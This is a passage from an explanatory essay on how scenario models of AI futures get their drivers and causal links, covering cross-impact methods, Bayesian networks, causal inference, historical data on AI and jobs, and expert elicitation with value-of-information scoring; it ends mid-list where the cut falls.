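# Where scenario models of AI futures get their drivers and causal links

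## Drivers, links and the evidence a scenario model needs

A scenario model of AI futures is a set of factors that could shape how artificial intelligence develops, and claims about how those factors affect one another. Its user can change the state of one factor and work out what follows for the rest, so a model yields many paths through the future, while a written scenario follows only one. Few of the factors that matter for advanced AI have long historical records, and some are events that have never happened, so model builders rely on people's judgement as well as data.

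The method is decades older than today's AI. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes a card game called Future, which Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised for Kaiser Aluminum in the mid-1960s. Each card listed one possible event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the chances of other events. For example, event 12 might go up by 10 percent and event 53 down by 15. By the end, the players had sorted the cards into a stack of events that had happened and a stack of those that had not.

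The game has all the parts of a scenario model. A *driver* is a factor whose state affects how the future unfolds. Each card is a driver. A *state* is one of the values a driver can take, and each card has two. A *link* is a claim that the state of one driver changes the probability or size of another. It has a direction, a strength and often a delay. The lines on the back of each card are links. A *scenario* is one combination or sequence of driver states, told as a possible future, like the two stacks at the end of a game. The whole deck is the *scenario model*.

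Terms vary between fields. Gordon uses "event" where statisticians use "variable". Risk analysts use "scenario" more narrowly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a risk scenario as a sequence of causal steps from a source of risk to a harm. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) proposes charting routes to human-level AI with scenario maps, in which each node is an entire scenario. Anyone who copies a node from one diagram into another should therefore check what it represents.

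### What counts as a driver

UN Global Pulse's *Consult Our Foresight Glossary* defines a trend as a direction of change that people have observed over time and that may continue or shift. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science, treats a driver as a trend that acts on the policy area under study. It advises workshops to include the direction in the driver's name, listing "Sustained economic growth in China" rather than "The Economy". This makes the list clear, but in a model, a driver with "sustained" in its name has no state for growth stopping. A modeller would do better to call the driver "Chinese economic growth" and make "sustained" and "stalled" two of its states.

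GO-Science also separates critical uncertainties, which are important factors whose outcomes are uncertain, from predetermined elements, which are important but have a certain outcome. Predetermined elements belong in the background description, because a driver with only one possible outcome produces no new scenarios.

An indicator is something we measure to learn the state of a driver. The standard example is the barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When air pressure falls, the mercury drops, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. The mercury helps us predict the storm but does not influence it. In AI futures, a count of newspaper articles about an "AI race" might track rivalry between states quite well, but silencing the newspapers would leave most of the rivalry in place.

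An outcome is a factor whose probability the model's builder wants to know. Whether a factor is an outcome depends on the model's purpose. A treaty is an outcome for a diplomat who wants to know whether one is achievable, but a driver for someone estimating the harm it might prevent.

A builder then needs evidence for which drivers to include, which links exist between them, and how strong those links are. Omitting a driver is the hardest mistake to detect from inside the model because, as Gordon notes, any influence missing from the set of events is completely absent from the study. Omitting a link is also a substantive claim, because in the causal graphs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes, a missing arrow from X to Y means that X is not a direct cause of Y. The arrows show which factors depend on which, but not by how much or in what form.

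Evidence that serves one of these needs may be useless for another. A historian of arms control may be able to explain how a crisis pushes governments towards a treaty but have no defensible estimate of the size of that effect. A well-run forecast may give a treaty a 15 percent chance without any explanation of what would change that probability.

### A five-factor example

Five yes/no factors are enough to show how the pieces fit together:

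- **W**: a serious AI incident occurs.
- **A**: AI systems come to do most AI research themselves (automated AI research).
- **R**: rivalry between the United States and China escalates.
- **T**: a binding international agreement on AI enters into force.
- **H**: AI causes large-scale harm.

Seven links connect the variables. R raises A because governments and firms that fear losing a race push harder to automate research. R also raises W because the same fear leads them to shorten testing, and A raises W because new systems arrive faster than people can check them. R lowers T because rivals find it harder to make binding commitments, while W raises T by making the danger obvious. Finally, A raises H and T lowers it.

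These links are assumptions for illustration, and both they and the missing links are open to dispute. Because there is no arrow from R to H, the model implies that rivalry causes large-scale harm only through the other factors, which excludes a war fought with AI weapons. A reader who objects can point to the exact arrow they would add, whereas a missing assumption is harder to pinpoint in an essay.

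The factors also need tighter definitions before anyone can attach numbers to them. The thresholds for W and H need to be far enough apart that a serious incident does not automatically count as large-scale harm. All five factors need a deadline, and some need an order, because we could know that W and T had both happened by 2035 without knowing whether the incident came before the treaty. The link from W to T therefore needs a delay as well as a strength.

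### What one observes and what one brings about

The strength of a link can mean two different things. One is the conditional probability P(Y | X), which is how likely Y is if X is observed. By definition, it equals the probability that X and Y both happen, divided by the probability of X. In the barometer example, P(storm | low reading) is high because storms follow most sharp falls in the mercury.

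The interventional probability, P(Y | do X), is how likely Y is if an action from outside the model brings X about. If somebody forces the barometer's mercury down by hand, P(storm | do low reading) is just the ordinary chance of a storm. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses the same thought experiment and gives the answer as zero, but that is the effect on the weather, and the chance of rain is unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the model's arrows to explain the difference between observing and intervening. An observed value carries information about its cause, and so about that cause's other effects. An intervention overrides the usual causes, which amounts to deleting every arrow that points into X.

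Air pressure is the confounder in this case, a factor that affects both X and Y and so makes them move together even without a link between them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls the disagreement between the conditional and the interventional statement "confounding".

Which of the two numbers a person needs depends on the decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella with someone in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella decision needs only a good prediction of rain. The rain dance is worth paying for only if dancing causes rain. They put the point in a formula, where π is the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome:

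dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on the outcome Y, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is the effect of the action on Y, and estimating it requires causal evidence. Many real decisions involve both terms.

In the five-factor example, an insurer pricing cover against AI damage after a treaty has come into force needs only a prediction, P(H | T). It doesn't matter why treaty worlds are safer. A government deciding whether to spend years negotiating the treaty needs P(H | do T). The two figures can differ because of rivalry (R). If treaties mostly come about where rivalry was already low, part of the safety in those worlds comes from the low rivalry, and P(H | T) overstates the treaty's benefit. There is also a bias in the other direction, because treaties tend to follow incidents, and incidents are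 more common where automated research has arrived. The arrows alone don't show which bias is stronger. With numbers for every link, a builder can correct for both by comparing worlds that are alike in R and W, the two factors that point to T.

So forecasting requires the conditional probability, while choosing a policy requires the interventional one. Modelers should label each number they take from a source as conditional or interventional.

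### The main forms of model

To use a **morphological table**, a builder lists the states of each driver, forms every combination and discards those they judge inconsistent. GO-Science gives a small version, a grid that compares each outcome with every other and marks "No" where two would not happen together. The five-factor example has 32 combinations. If a builder decides that escalating rivalry and a binding agreement cannot coexist, that removes eight and leaves 24. Ruling out the pair is a much stronger claim than "R lowers T", which a plain yes/no grid cannot express, although the toolkit also allows scores from −2 to +2. The table also does not show causal direction.

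A **cross-impact matrix** has a row and a column for every driver, and each cell records how one driver affects another. The usual question, in Gordon's wording, is "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" In his four-event illustration, event 1 has an initial probability of 0.25, which rises to 0.60 if event 2 occurs. This wording doesn't specify whether someone observes m or causes it. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, contrasts cross-impact analysis, which it says establishes correlations, with causal mapping. Gordon, however, uses the finished matrix to test the effects of new policies, which are interventions. A matrix can support that use only if the experts who filled it in had causes in mind.

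A **Bayesian network** is a graph of factors in which each has a table of probabilities given the factors that point to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) draws its risk scenarios this way, partly to make their assumptions visible. For the running example the network amounts to one product:

P(R, A, W, T, H) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(W | R, A) × P(T | R, W) × P(H | A, T)

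Filling in the five terms takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 15 probabilities, against 31 for a builder who assumes nothing about which links are absent. To calculate the effect of imposing a treaty, the builder removes the fourth term and sets T to "yes" in the fifth. This is valid only if the arrows represent causes, and the arrows in a Bayesian network may represent only statistical dependence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists explicit structure and the ability to update on new evidence among the strengths of these networks. Its reservations are about how computation and the number of parameters scale, and about the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts.

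A Bayesian network also cannot contain loops. A treaty might ease the rivalry that had stood in its way, and it would probably work by restricting automated research, but adding an arrow from T back to R or to A would create a loop. The builder can avoid this by splitting a factor by date, so that rivalry in 2027 affects a treaty in 2029 and the treaty affects rivalry in 2031, but this adds more factors to the model. A **system-dynamics diagram** is mainly for representing loops. It shows quantities that build up or run down over time, the flows that change them, and the delays in between, and a computer then simulates the whole system step by step. It suits rivalry, which comes in degrees, better than a treaty, which either enters into force or does not. Modelers can also combine the forms. Gordon credits John Stover with first exploring a combination of system dynamics and cross-impact,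 in a 1975 simulation of Uruguay's economy.

### How the number of judgements grows

A model with n yes/no drivers has 2ⁿ combinations of states and n² − n ordered pairs of drivers, counting "W affects T" and "T affects W" separately.

| Yes/no drivers | Combinations of states | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 20 |
| 9 | 512 | 72 |
| 25 | about 33.6 million | 600 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1,560 |

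Gordon says most cross-impact studies use between 10 and 40 events, so an expert panel has to judge between 90 and 1,560 pairs. At one minute a pair, judging the 600 pairs among 25 drivers would take ten hours.

Some methods need more than one number per pair of drivers. Cross-impact balance analysis, a variant of cross-impact analysis, scores how strongly each state of one driver supports or hinders each state of another. With yes/no drivers, that means four scores per ordered pair, or 288 for nine drivers and 2,400 for 25. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which uses a language model to simulate a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition, also collects a confidence level with each score.

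Even a full matrix of pairs cannot record conditions that involve a third driver. For example, an incident (W) might lead to a treaty (T) only when rivalry (R) is low. The matrix has a single cell for W's effect on T, whereas the network's table for T has a separate entry for each combination of W and R. But every additional yes/no factor pointing at T doubles the table, and with eight such factors it has 256 entries. Builders keep the work manageable by using fewer drivers, leaving out weak links, or assuming that influences combine in some simple way, and each of these choices adds an assumption about the world.

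This material comes from five kinds of source. Historical data cover past cases and measured trends. Experts give judgements about drivers and links, often as numbers, in surveys and interviews. Published scenarios and foresight reports contain drivers and causal claims that others have already worked out. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms produce probabilities on precisely worded questions. In workshops, games and similar exercises, participants build or act out possible futures together.

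## What historical data can and cannot supply

Historical data record what has already happened, but a scenario model needs claims about the future. Builders can derive these claims from the data by extending a trend, taking a base rate from similar past cases, estimating how much one factor changed another, or reasoning by analogy with an earlier technology. Each method supplies a different part of the model.

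### Four uses of the past

A builder can extend a trend to estimate where a single driver is heading. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) mentions that AI performance on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. A straight line through those two points reaches 139 percent in 2025, which is impossible. A logistic curve, which flattens as it nears the maximum, reaches 99 percent. Two data points can't show which curve is right, so the builder also needs some view of why the scores are rising. Even a good extension gives only the likely state of one driver, here AI coding ability. It can't supply a causal link, because it involves only one factor.

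A base rate gives a driver its starting probability. For the treaty in the five-factor example (T), a builder might take seven well-known arms treaties as the reference class: those on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear tests, landmines, the arms trade and the prohibition of nuclear weapons. If success means entering into force, the base rate is 86 percent, because all but the comprehensive nuclear test ban have done so. If success means having both the United States and China as members, only three treaties qualify and the base rate is 43 percent. Adding the treaties on outer space and the seabed, which both countries have joined, raises the lower figure to 56 percent.

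All of these treaties also reached an agreed text. A list of treaties leaves out failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which never got that far. All three percentages are therefore too high for an AI agreement that nobody has started to negotiate. To get the strength of a link from a reference class, the builder has to split the class by the state of another driver, such as whether a serious incident came before the talks. The result is a conditional probability, P(T | W).

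Causal estimation can supply both a causal link and an estimate of how much changing the cause would change the effect. The researcher compares cases where the suspected cause was strong with cases where it was weak, and tries to adjust for other differences between them. The main AI example so far is the effect of AI on entry-level jobs, which is still disputed.

An analogy compares AI with a whole earlier episode. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) reports that the economists Doug Elmendorf, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner compare AI with the "China shock", the surge of cheap Chinese exports in the early 2000s. Other researchers estimate that the shock eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs between 2000 and 2007. In the economists' AI scenario, 3 million people are out of work at any given time. The comparison gives a sense of scale. It also suggests the concentration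 of job losses in particular towns as a driver, which a national unemployment rate would hide. It doesn't show how strong the causal link between AI and job losses is, because imports and AI displace workers in different ways.

### The argument that history runs out

A sceptic can argue that historical data cannot supply the most important links. The key drivers of advanced AI have no precedent. A link estimated from the past holds only while the system around it stays the same, and advanced AI would change the system. Where precedents do exist, there are too few to measure anything.

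The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, started its work on AI scenarios with 25 candidate drivers, which vary in how much historical precedent they have. Some, such as a global recession or a US presidential election, have many precedents. Others resemble past events. For example, AI has never raised US unemployment by five percentage points, but recessions have. A few have nothing comparable, such as AI agents that can speed up all of AI research at least threefold, or a jump from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month.

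Historical data exist for a good part of the list, but not for automated research, on which much of the rest depends. In the five-factor example, three of the seven links involve automated research (A), and no historical dataset contains a case of any of those three.

The usual reply is that an unprecedented event can have parts with precedents. CFG's threefold speed-up is an example. Suppose research consists of steps that follow one another, and AI does a share s of the work in almost no time. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s). A threefold speed-up therefore needs s to reach two-thirds. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers have used since the 1960s to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. The builder can then draw on a short record of how quickly the share of research tasks that AI can do is growing,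 and on many cases from electrification and computing of how quickly organisations hand over tasks to new machines.

Decomposition helps, but errors multiply. If a forecast is the product of five estimates and each is 1.5 times too high, the result is 7.6 times too high. The calculation also holds s fixed, but faster research might produce AI that can do more of the research, raising s again. That feedback is the unprecedented part, and none of the records for the separate pieces covers it. Decomposition is still worth doing, mainly because it splits a question with no evidence into several with some evidence and one with none, which shows builders exactly where they have to rely on judgement.

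### When the system changes

Economists call the claim about changing systems the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that statistical models fitted to past data cannot predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour in response to it. The standard example is the past relationship between high inflation and low unemployment. Once a government tries to lower unemployment by keeping inflation permanently higher, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages, and the relationship no longer holds.

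The same could happen to the link from incidents to treaties. If developers learn that a serious incident tends to bring a treaty, they have a reason to hide incidents, and the link's past strength no longer applies. Automated research could also break the link, even if expectations stay the same. The treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons took two to four years to enter into force after signature, which may be too slow if AI systems change every month. Elmendorf similarly told Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on the labour market so far have very little power to predict its effects in five, ten or fifteen years.

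Lucas's remedy was to build models on things that policy changes don't affect, such as people's preferences and production technology. This helps less with AI scenarios, where production technology itself changes.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim give a partial answer in *External Validity* (2014), which sets out when a causal effect found in one setting carries over to another. The researcher draws a causal graph and marks every place where the two settings differ. If the graph shows that the differences matter only through some background factor Z, which X does not affect, the effect in the new setting is:

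P\*(Y | do X) = Σ P(Y | do X, z) × P\*(z), summed over the values z of Z

P stands for the old setting and P\* for the new one. For example, someone may want to use the results of a Los Angeles medical trial in New York, where people are older. They can estimate the effect in New York by taking the effect within each age group from the Los Angeles trial and weighting it by the size of that group in New York.

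Rivalry (R) can have the same role as age for the link from incidents to treaties. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with earlier technologies an incident raised the chance of a treaty by 30 percentage points when rivalry was low and by 5 points when it was high, and that rivalry was low in 60 percent of cases. The average effect was then 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 points. If the builder expects low rivalry in only 20 percent of AI futures, the average effect falls to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points. Using the historical average in the model would make the link twice as strong as it should be.

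A model builder can still use a causal link after the system changes if they know what changed and have past cases of each state. Reweighting those cases can correct for a world with more rivalry, because history includes periods of both high and low rivalry, but not for a world with automated research, which has no past cases. Reweighting also assumes that the effect at each level of rivalry is the same for AI as for, say, chemical weapons, and the formula offers no way to check that.

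### Too few cases

Political events provide too few cases to estimate probabilities precisely. Three treaties in seven efforts is a rate of 43 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 82 percent. Measuring a causal link is harder still. To have a good chance of detecting that an incident raises the probability of a treaty from 30 to 50 percent, a study would need around 90 cases with an incident and 90 without, and nobody could find that many comparable treaty efforts.

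A small record can still support a weaker claim. In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests with Britain. One well-documented sequence like this is a good reason to include a link from incidents to treaties, but it gives almost no basis for estimating the link's strength.

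Some causal links are hard to establish even with plenty of data. Labour markets produce millions of records a month, but the effect of AI on jobs is still not easy to establish.

### A link that the data leave in dispute

Entry-level hiring has fallen in several rich countries since 2022, and economists disagree about how much of the fall AI explains.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using ratings of how far language models could take over each job's tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is about 19 percent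 lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The declines are also largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

The economists call these facts descriptive, not estimates of a causal effect. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 when they control for the share of college graduates in each occupation. It is unclear whether they should control for this. If the pandemic damaged the skills of recent graduates, education is a confounder and the smaller figure is better. If AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, education is the channel through which AI works, and the control removes part of the effect they want to measure. The size of the gap also depends on the sample. From 2022 to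 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the confidence interval includes zero.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that the missing factor is remote work. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners at a distance, so firms that went remote have a reason to hire experienced people. This complicates the study of AI's effects because the same occupations are exposed to both remote work and AI. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, and the rank correlation across occupations is 0.77.

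Their data cover 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million online job postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They use a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in more exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones, first for each exposure alone and then for both together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later ran nearly the same regression on the ADP data and got the opposite result. The table shows the change in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure.

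| Data | AI alone | AI, with remote work included | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online profiles, four countries, 2023–25 | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| ADP payrolls, US, 2025 | −1.06 | −1.52 | −0.32 | +0.59 |

The first row shows confounding. When two exposures correlate and a regression includes only one, its coefficient absorbs part of the other's effect. The amount absorbed is the correlation multiplied by the other's coefficient when both are included. With a correlation of 0.66, the coefficient for AI alone should be −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) ≈ −1.35, and for remote work alone −1.42 + 0.66 × (−0.41) ≈ −1.69. Lambert and Schindler found almost exactly these values. On their data, about 70 percent of the apparent AI effect comes from remote work.

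Among firms with similar exposure to remote work and AI, those that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later cut the junior share of their hiring by about one percentage point more than the others. The same test has not been done for AI, and no dataset of comparable size records which firms adopted it.

The second row is hard to reconcile with the first. The ADP version defines "junior" by age, while the original uses a seniority label that a data company assigns to each job, so the two studies may be measuring somewhat different things. Also, with both exposures included, the ADP version's AI coefficient for 2018, measured against 2019, is −0.59. It should be close to zero, because both years came before the pandemic and ChatGPT. AI-exposed occupations were evidently changing in other ways too, so it is risky to attribute all of the later fall to AI.

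Other evidence doesn't settle whether AI or remote work reduced young graduates' employment. Tedeschi (2026), in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, notes that employment has also fallen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Few of their jobs are remote either, so neither explanation fits this decline well. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming suggests that remote work turned junior office jobs into separate digital tasks that AI could then take over. If he is right, remote work and AI are steps in one causal chain, and it makes less sense to divide the blame between them.

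The most direct evidence of a link comes from people who make hiring decisions. According to People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%*, about a third of machine learning managers at the AI company Anthropic reported hiring less because of AI. At least some other firms probably do the same, but a leading AI developer is a poor guide to how common this is.

A scenario model can reasonably include a link from AI adoption to entry-level hiring, with remote work as a separate driver. The link's strength should be a range, and the two joint estimates suggest about −0.4 to −1.5 percentage points per standard deviation. The range is this wide despite hundreds of millions of records because they cover only one sudden shift to remote work and one arrival of generative AI, which came less than three years apart and affected many of the same occupations.

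### Analogies with earlier technologies

When there is no past variation to measure, analogy may be the only way to use history, and people who build scenarios disagree about how useful it is. CFG says that historical analogies are limited by unprecedented rates of progress, AI that improves AI research, and uncertainty about geopolitics and governance. These features create rapid feedback loops, on which earlier technologies offer little guidance, since an atomic bomb does not help to design the next one.

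Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, defend thought experiments about history. They ask what would have happened if atomic weapons had been ready about a decade earlier. Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, when the war was nearly over. About a decade earlier, the bomb would have arrived during the Great Depression, as Hitler rearmed Germany and Japan expanded in Asia. Virmajoki and Laakkonen conclude that a technology's effects depend on when it arrives and what the world is like at the time, so anyone studying AI needs scenarios for society as well as for the technology.

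They also raise the objection that nobody can observe a history that did not happen, so using one to think about the future may just be "speculation after speculation". They reply that a careful researcher can keep such thought experiments under control, and cite Virmajoki's earlier work. This reply is rather thin, as their own example shows. They say that atomic weapons in the 1930s might have deterred war or might have led to early use. Because the analogy allows both outcomes, it cannot establish whether the weapon makes war more or less likely, let alone by how much.

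The atomic case can still improve the model by suggesting that the intensity of the rivalry matters when automated research arrives. In the five-factor example, the effect of A on large-scale harm may therefore depend on R. CFG's objection about feedback applies to strengths and delays, which depend on how fast the technology moves, but not to this use of history. CFG also relies on analogy for its drivers, since its list describes rivalry between the United States and China as a possible "arms race".

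A second analogy is a useful check on the first. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty entered into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, so a model builder who looked only at nuclear weapons might put a delay of decades on the link from W to T. Nuclear power suggests a very short delay between a catastrophe and a binding agreement. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and a convention that obliges its members to report nuclear accidents was in force by the end of October. Governments give up much less by reporting accidents than by giving up weapons. The two cases together suggest splitting T into an agreement to share information and an agreement to limit development, each with its own delay.

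## Asking experts which drivers matter

Automated AI research (A) has never happened, so a builder cannot learn from historical data that it belongs in the model. People who study AI can suggest it. But if a builder only asks them what matters, they will often name broad topics such as "regulation" or "competition", which are hard to disagree with and have no clear states. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people make predictions, instead asks experts what would change their minds. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's forecast on a larger question.

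### From an interview to a question

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a project that FRI ran from May 2022 to October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interview lasted about an hour and began with a forecast of the probability that AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100.

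The interviewer then asked for events that would greatly raise the probability of extinction and that the interviewee thought were at least 10 percent likely to happen by 2030. After some brainstorming, the interviewee picked the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They did the same for 2050 and 2070, although people who expected faster progress could choose earlier dates. The result is a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network that leads from near-term events to the final outcome. The 10 percent minimum was meant to exclude spectacular events that almost certainly won't happen, though the interviewers found that people still leaned towards them.

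Most of these answers were too loose to check later, so a team of question writers turned them into 75 questions with exact conditions. For example, one interviewee imagined AI locking many people out of control over some important part of their lives, followed by an inadequate response. The final question leaves out the response and is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done any of several things, such as freezing the assets of 1 percent of a country's population for over a year or keeping 5 percent of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. The writers also adjusted thresholds when an event looked too certain or too unlikely to be informative.

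Someone building a scenario model who wants drivers should therefore go back to what the interviewee meant. Here the driver is something like "how far automated systems control people's access to money, votes and movement", and frozen bank accounts are an indicator of its state.

### Value of information

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used value of information (VOI), which is how much the answer to a question is expected to change a forecast, counting how likely each answer is. Take large-scale harm (H) from the five-factor example as the larger question, and call the possible crux C. Then:

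VOI = P(C) × D[P(H | C), P(H)] + P(not C) × D[P(H | not C), P(H)]

D measures how far a forecast moves from an old probability p to a new probability q. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D[q, p] = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose a forecaster puts P(H) at 10 percent and considers two cruxes, one fairly likely and one dramatic.

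| | Likely crux | Dramatic crux |
|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 20% | 1% |
| P(H \| C) | 30% | 90% |
| P(H \| not C) | 5% | 9.2% |
| D if the answer is yes | 0.222 bits | 2.536 bits |
| D if the answer is no | 0.024 bits | 0.0005 bits |
| VOI | 0.064 bits | 0.026 bits |
| VOI as a share of its maximum | 13.6% | 5.5% |

The forecaster can't choose P(H | not C) freely, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average 10 percent. The dramatic event would move the forecast much further than the likely event would. But there is a 99 percent chance that the dramatic event won't happen, and then the forecaster learns almost nothing.

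The last row is FRI's standardised measure. Raw VOI is unfair to people who are already confident, since someone who gives extinction one chance in a million has very little left to learn about it. Appendix 4 of the report therefore divides a question's VOI by the most that any question could achieve, which is the value of learning the outcome itself. That maximum equals the entropy of H, a measure of the forecaster's starting uncertainty:

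−0.1 × log₂(0.1) − 0.9 × log₂(0.9) = 0.469 bits

The likely crux scores 0.064 ÷ 0.469, or 13.6 percent, which is the share of the uncertainty about H that its answer would remove on average. A particular answer can still leave the forecaster less certain. If C happens, P(H) rises from 10 to 30 percent and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.88 bits. The appendix equates D with the fall in entropy after a "yes" answer alone, but the two are equal only when averaged over both answers.

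### How the interview questions scored

Full ratings take a long time, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these quick judgements, together with rankings from colleagues who stood in for the experts, to choose which questions should get full ratings. The same eight people eventually rated 13 of the interview questions in full. For comparison, they also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

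Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The 2030 interview questions scored about nine times higher than the platform questions, but both scores were low, averaging 1.2 percent and about 0.1 percent of the maximum VOI. One superforecaster's response to the top 2030 question, about AI locking people out, accounts for much of the gap. It gave the question a score of 25 percent, which raised the question's average to 3.55 percent. That person thought the event had a 0.5 percent chance of happening but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent, so half of the extinction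 risk they estimated came from scenarios where it happened. Without that response, the average for the 2030 interview questions falls to about 0.8 percent, which is still several times the platform figure.

The comparison is also between interview questions that had mostly passed a filter and platform questions chosen for popularity. The researchers included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the filter's ranking, and these scored 0.02 and 0.26 percent, no better than the best platform questions. The advantage therefore comes from interviewing and filtering together, and the filter was unreliable. It initially excluded the question that later scored highest, at 6.34 percent. That question was about AI killing more than a million people and the world's response failing to reduce the risk of a recurrence.

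McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The samples were tiny, and no difference between individual interview questions was statistically significant, so the ranking within the list means little. Forecasters often gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their other answers and had to revise them. Nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts or at forecasts decades ahead. The method is also laborious, requiring more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions. Experts were much keener to be interviewed than to rate questions afterwards.

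The study supports using interviews like these to find candidate drivers, at least when there is money to do them properly, but not using the VOI scores as weights in a model.

### Informative questions that are not causes

VOI uses only conditional probabilities, so it does not depend on whether C causes H. McCaslin and colleagues say that the links in their trees may be causal but don't have to be, and that they did not ask interviewees which links were causal.

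A factor can score well even if it is only a symptom of what causes the outcome. Suppose the likely crux in the table is a serious AI incident (W). Suppose also that automated research arrives in six out of seven worlds with an incident and in one out of seven without, and that large-scale harm (H) follows in 35 percent of worlds with automated research and in no others. Then P(H | W) is 6/7 × 35 = 30 percent and P(H | not W) is 1/7 × 35 = 5 percent. These are the figures in the table, so the incident scores 0.064 bits without having any effect on harm. In the five-factor model, incidents affect large-scale harm only through the treaty, and they make such harm less likely.

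Under the same assumptions, automated research would score 0.20 bits. A symptom that is informative only because of one cause can't score higher than that cause. But an interviewee might name only the symptom, particularly if it is easier to picture.

The opposite mistake is to discard a real cause because its VOI is low. Say a treaty would cut the chance of large-scale harm from 10 to 2 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of coming into force. Its VOI is about 0.0007 bits, less than an eightieth of the incident's. Someone who only wants to know what to watch for can ignore the treaty, but a government that could bring it about should put it near the top of the list. Similarly, AI research depends on electricity, but almost everyone expects the supply to continue, so a question about it would have a VOI close to zero.

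Builders can reduce both errors by asking experts a follow-up question, "If somebody made this happen, or prevented it, would your forecast change by the same amount?" FRI's interviewers did not ask this. If the expert says no, the event is at least partly an indicator, and builders can then ask what it indicates.

### Rating a list that already exists

Drawing up a list and asking experts to rate it takes much less effort. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions (drivers, in the terms used here) with 47 possible conditions (the drivers' states). They collected 42 surveys on each condition's impact and 79 on its likelihood from AI researchers, risk analysts and people with only a basic knowledge of AI safety.

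Their list is useful for splitting up drivers that are too coarse. The five-factor example treats rivalry (R) as a yes/no matter, whereas Kilian and colleagues give "race dynamics" four states:

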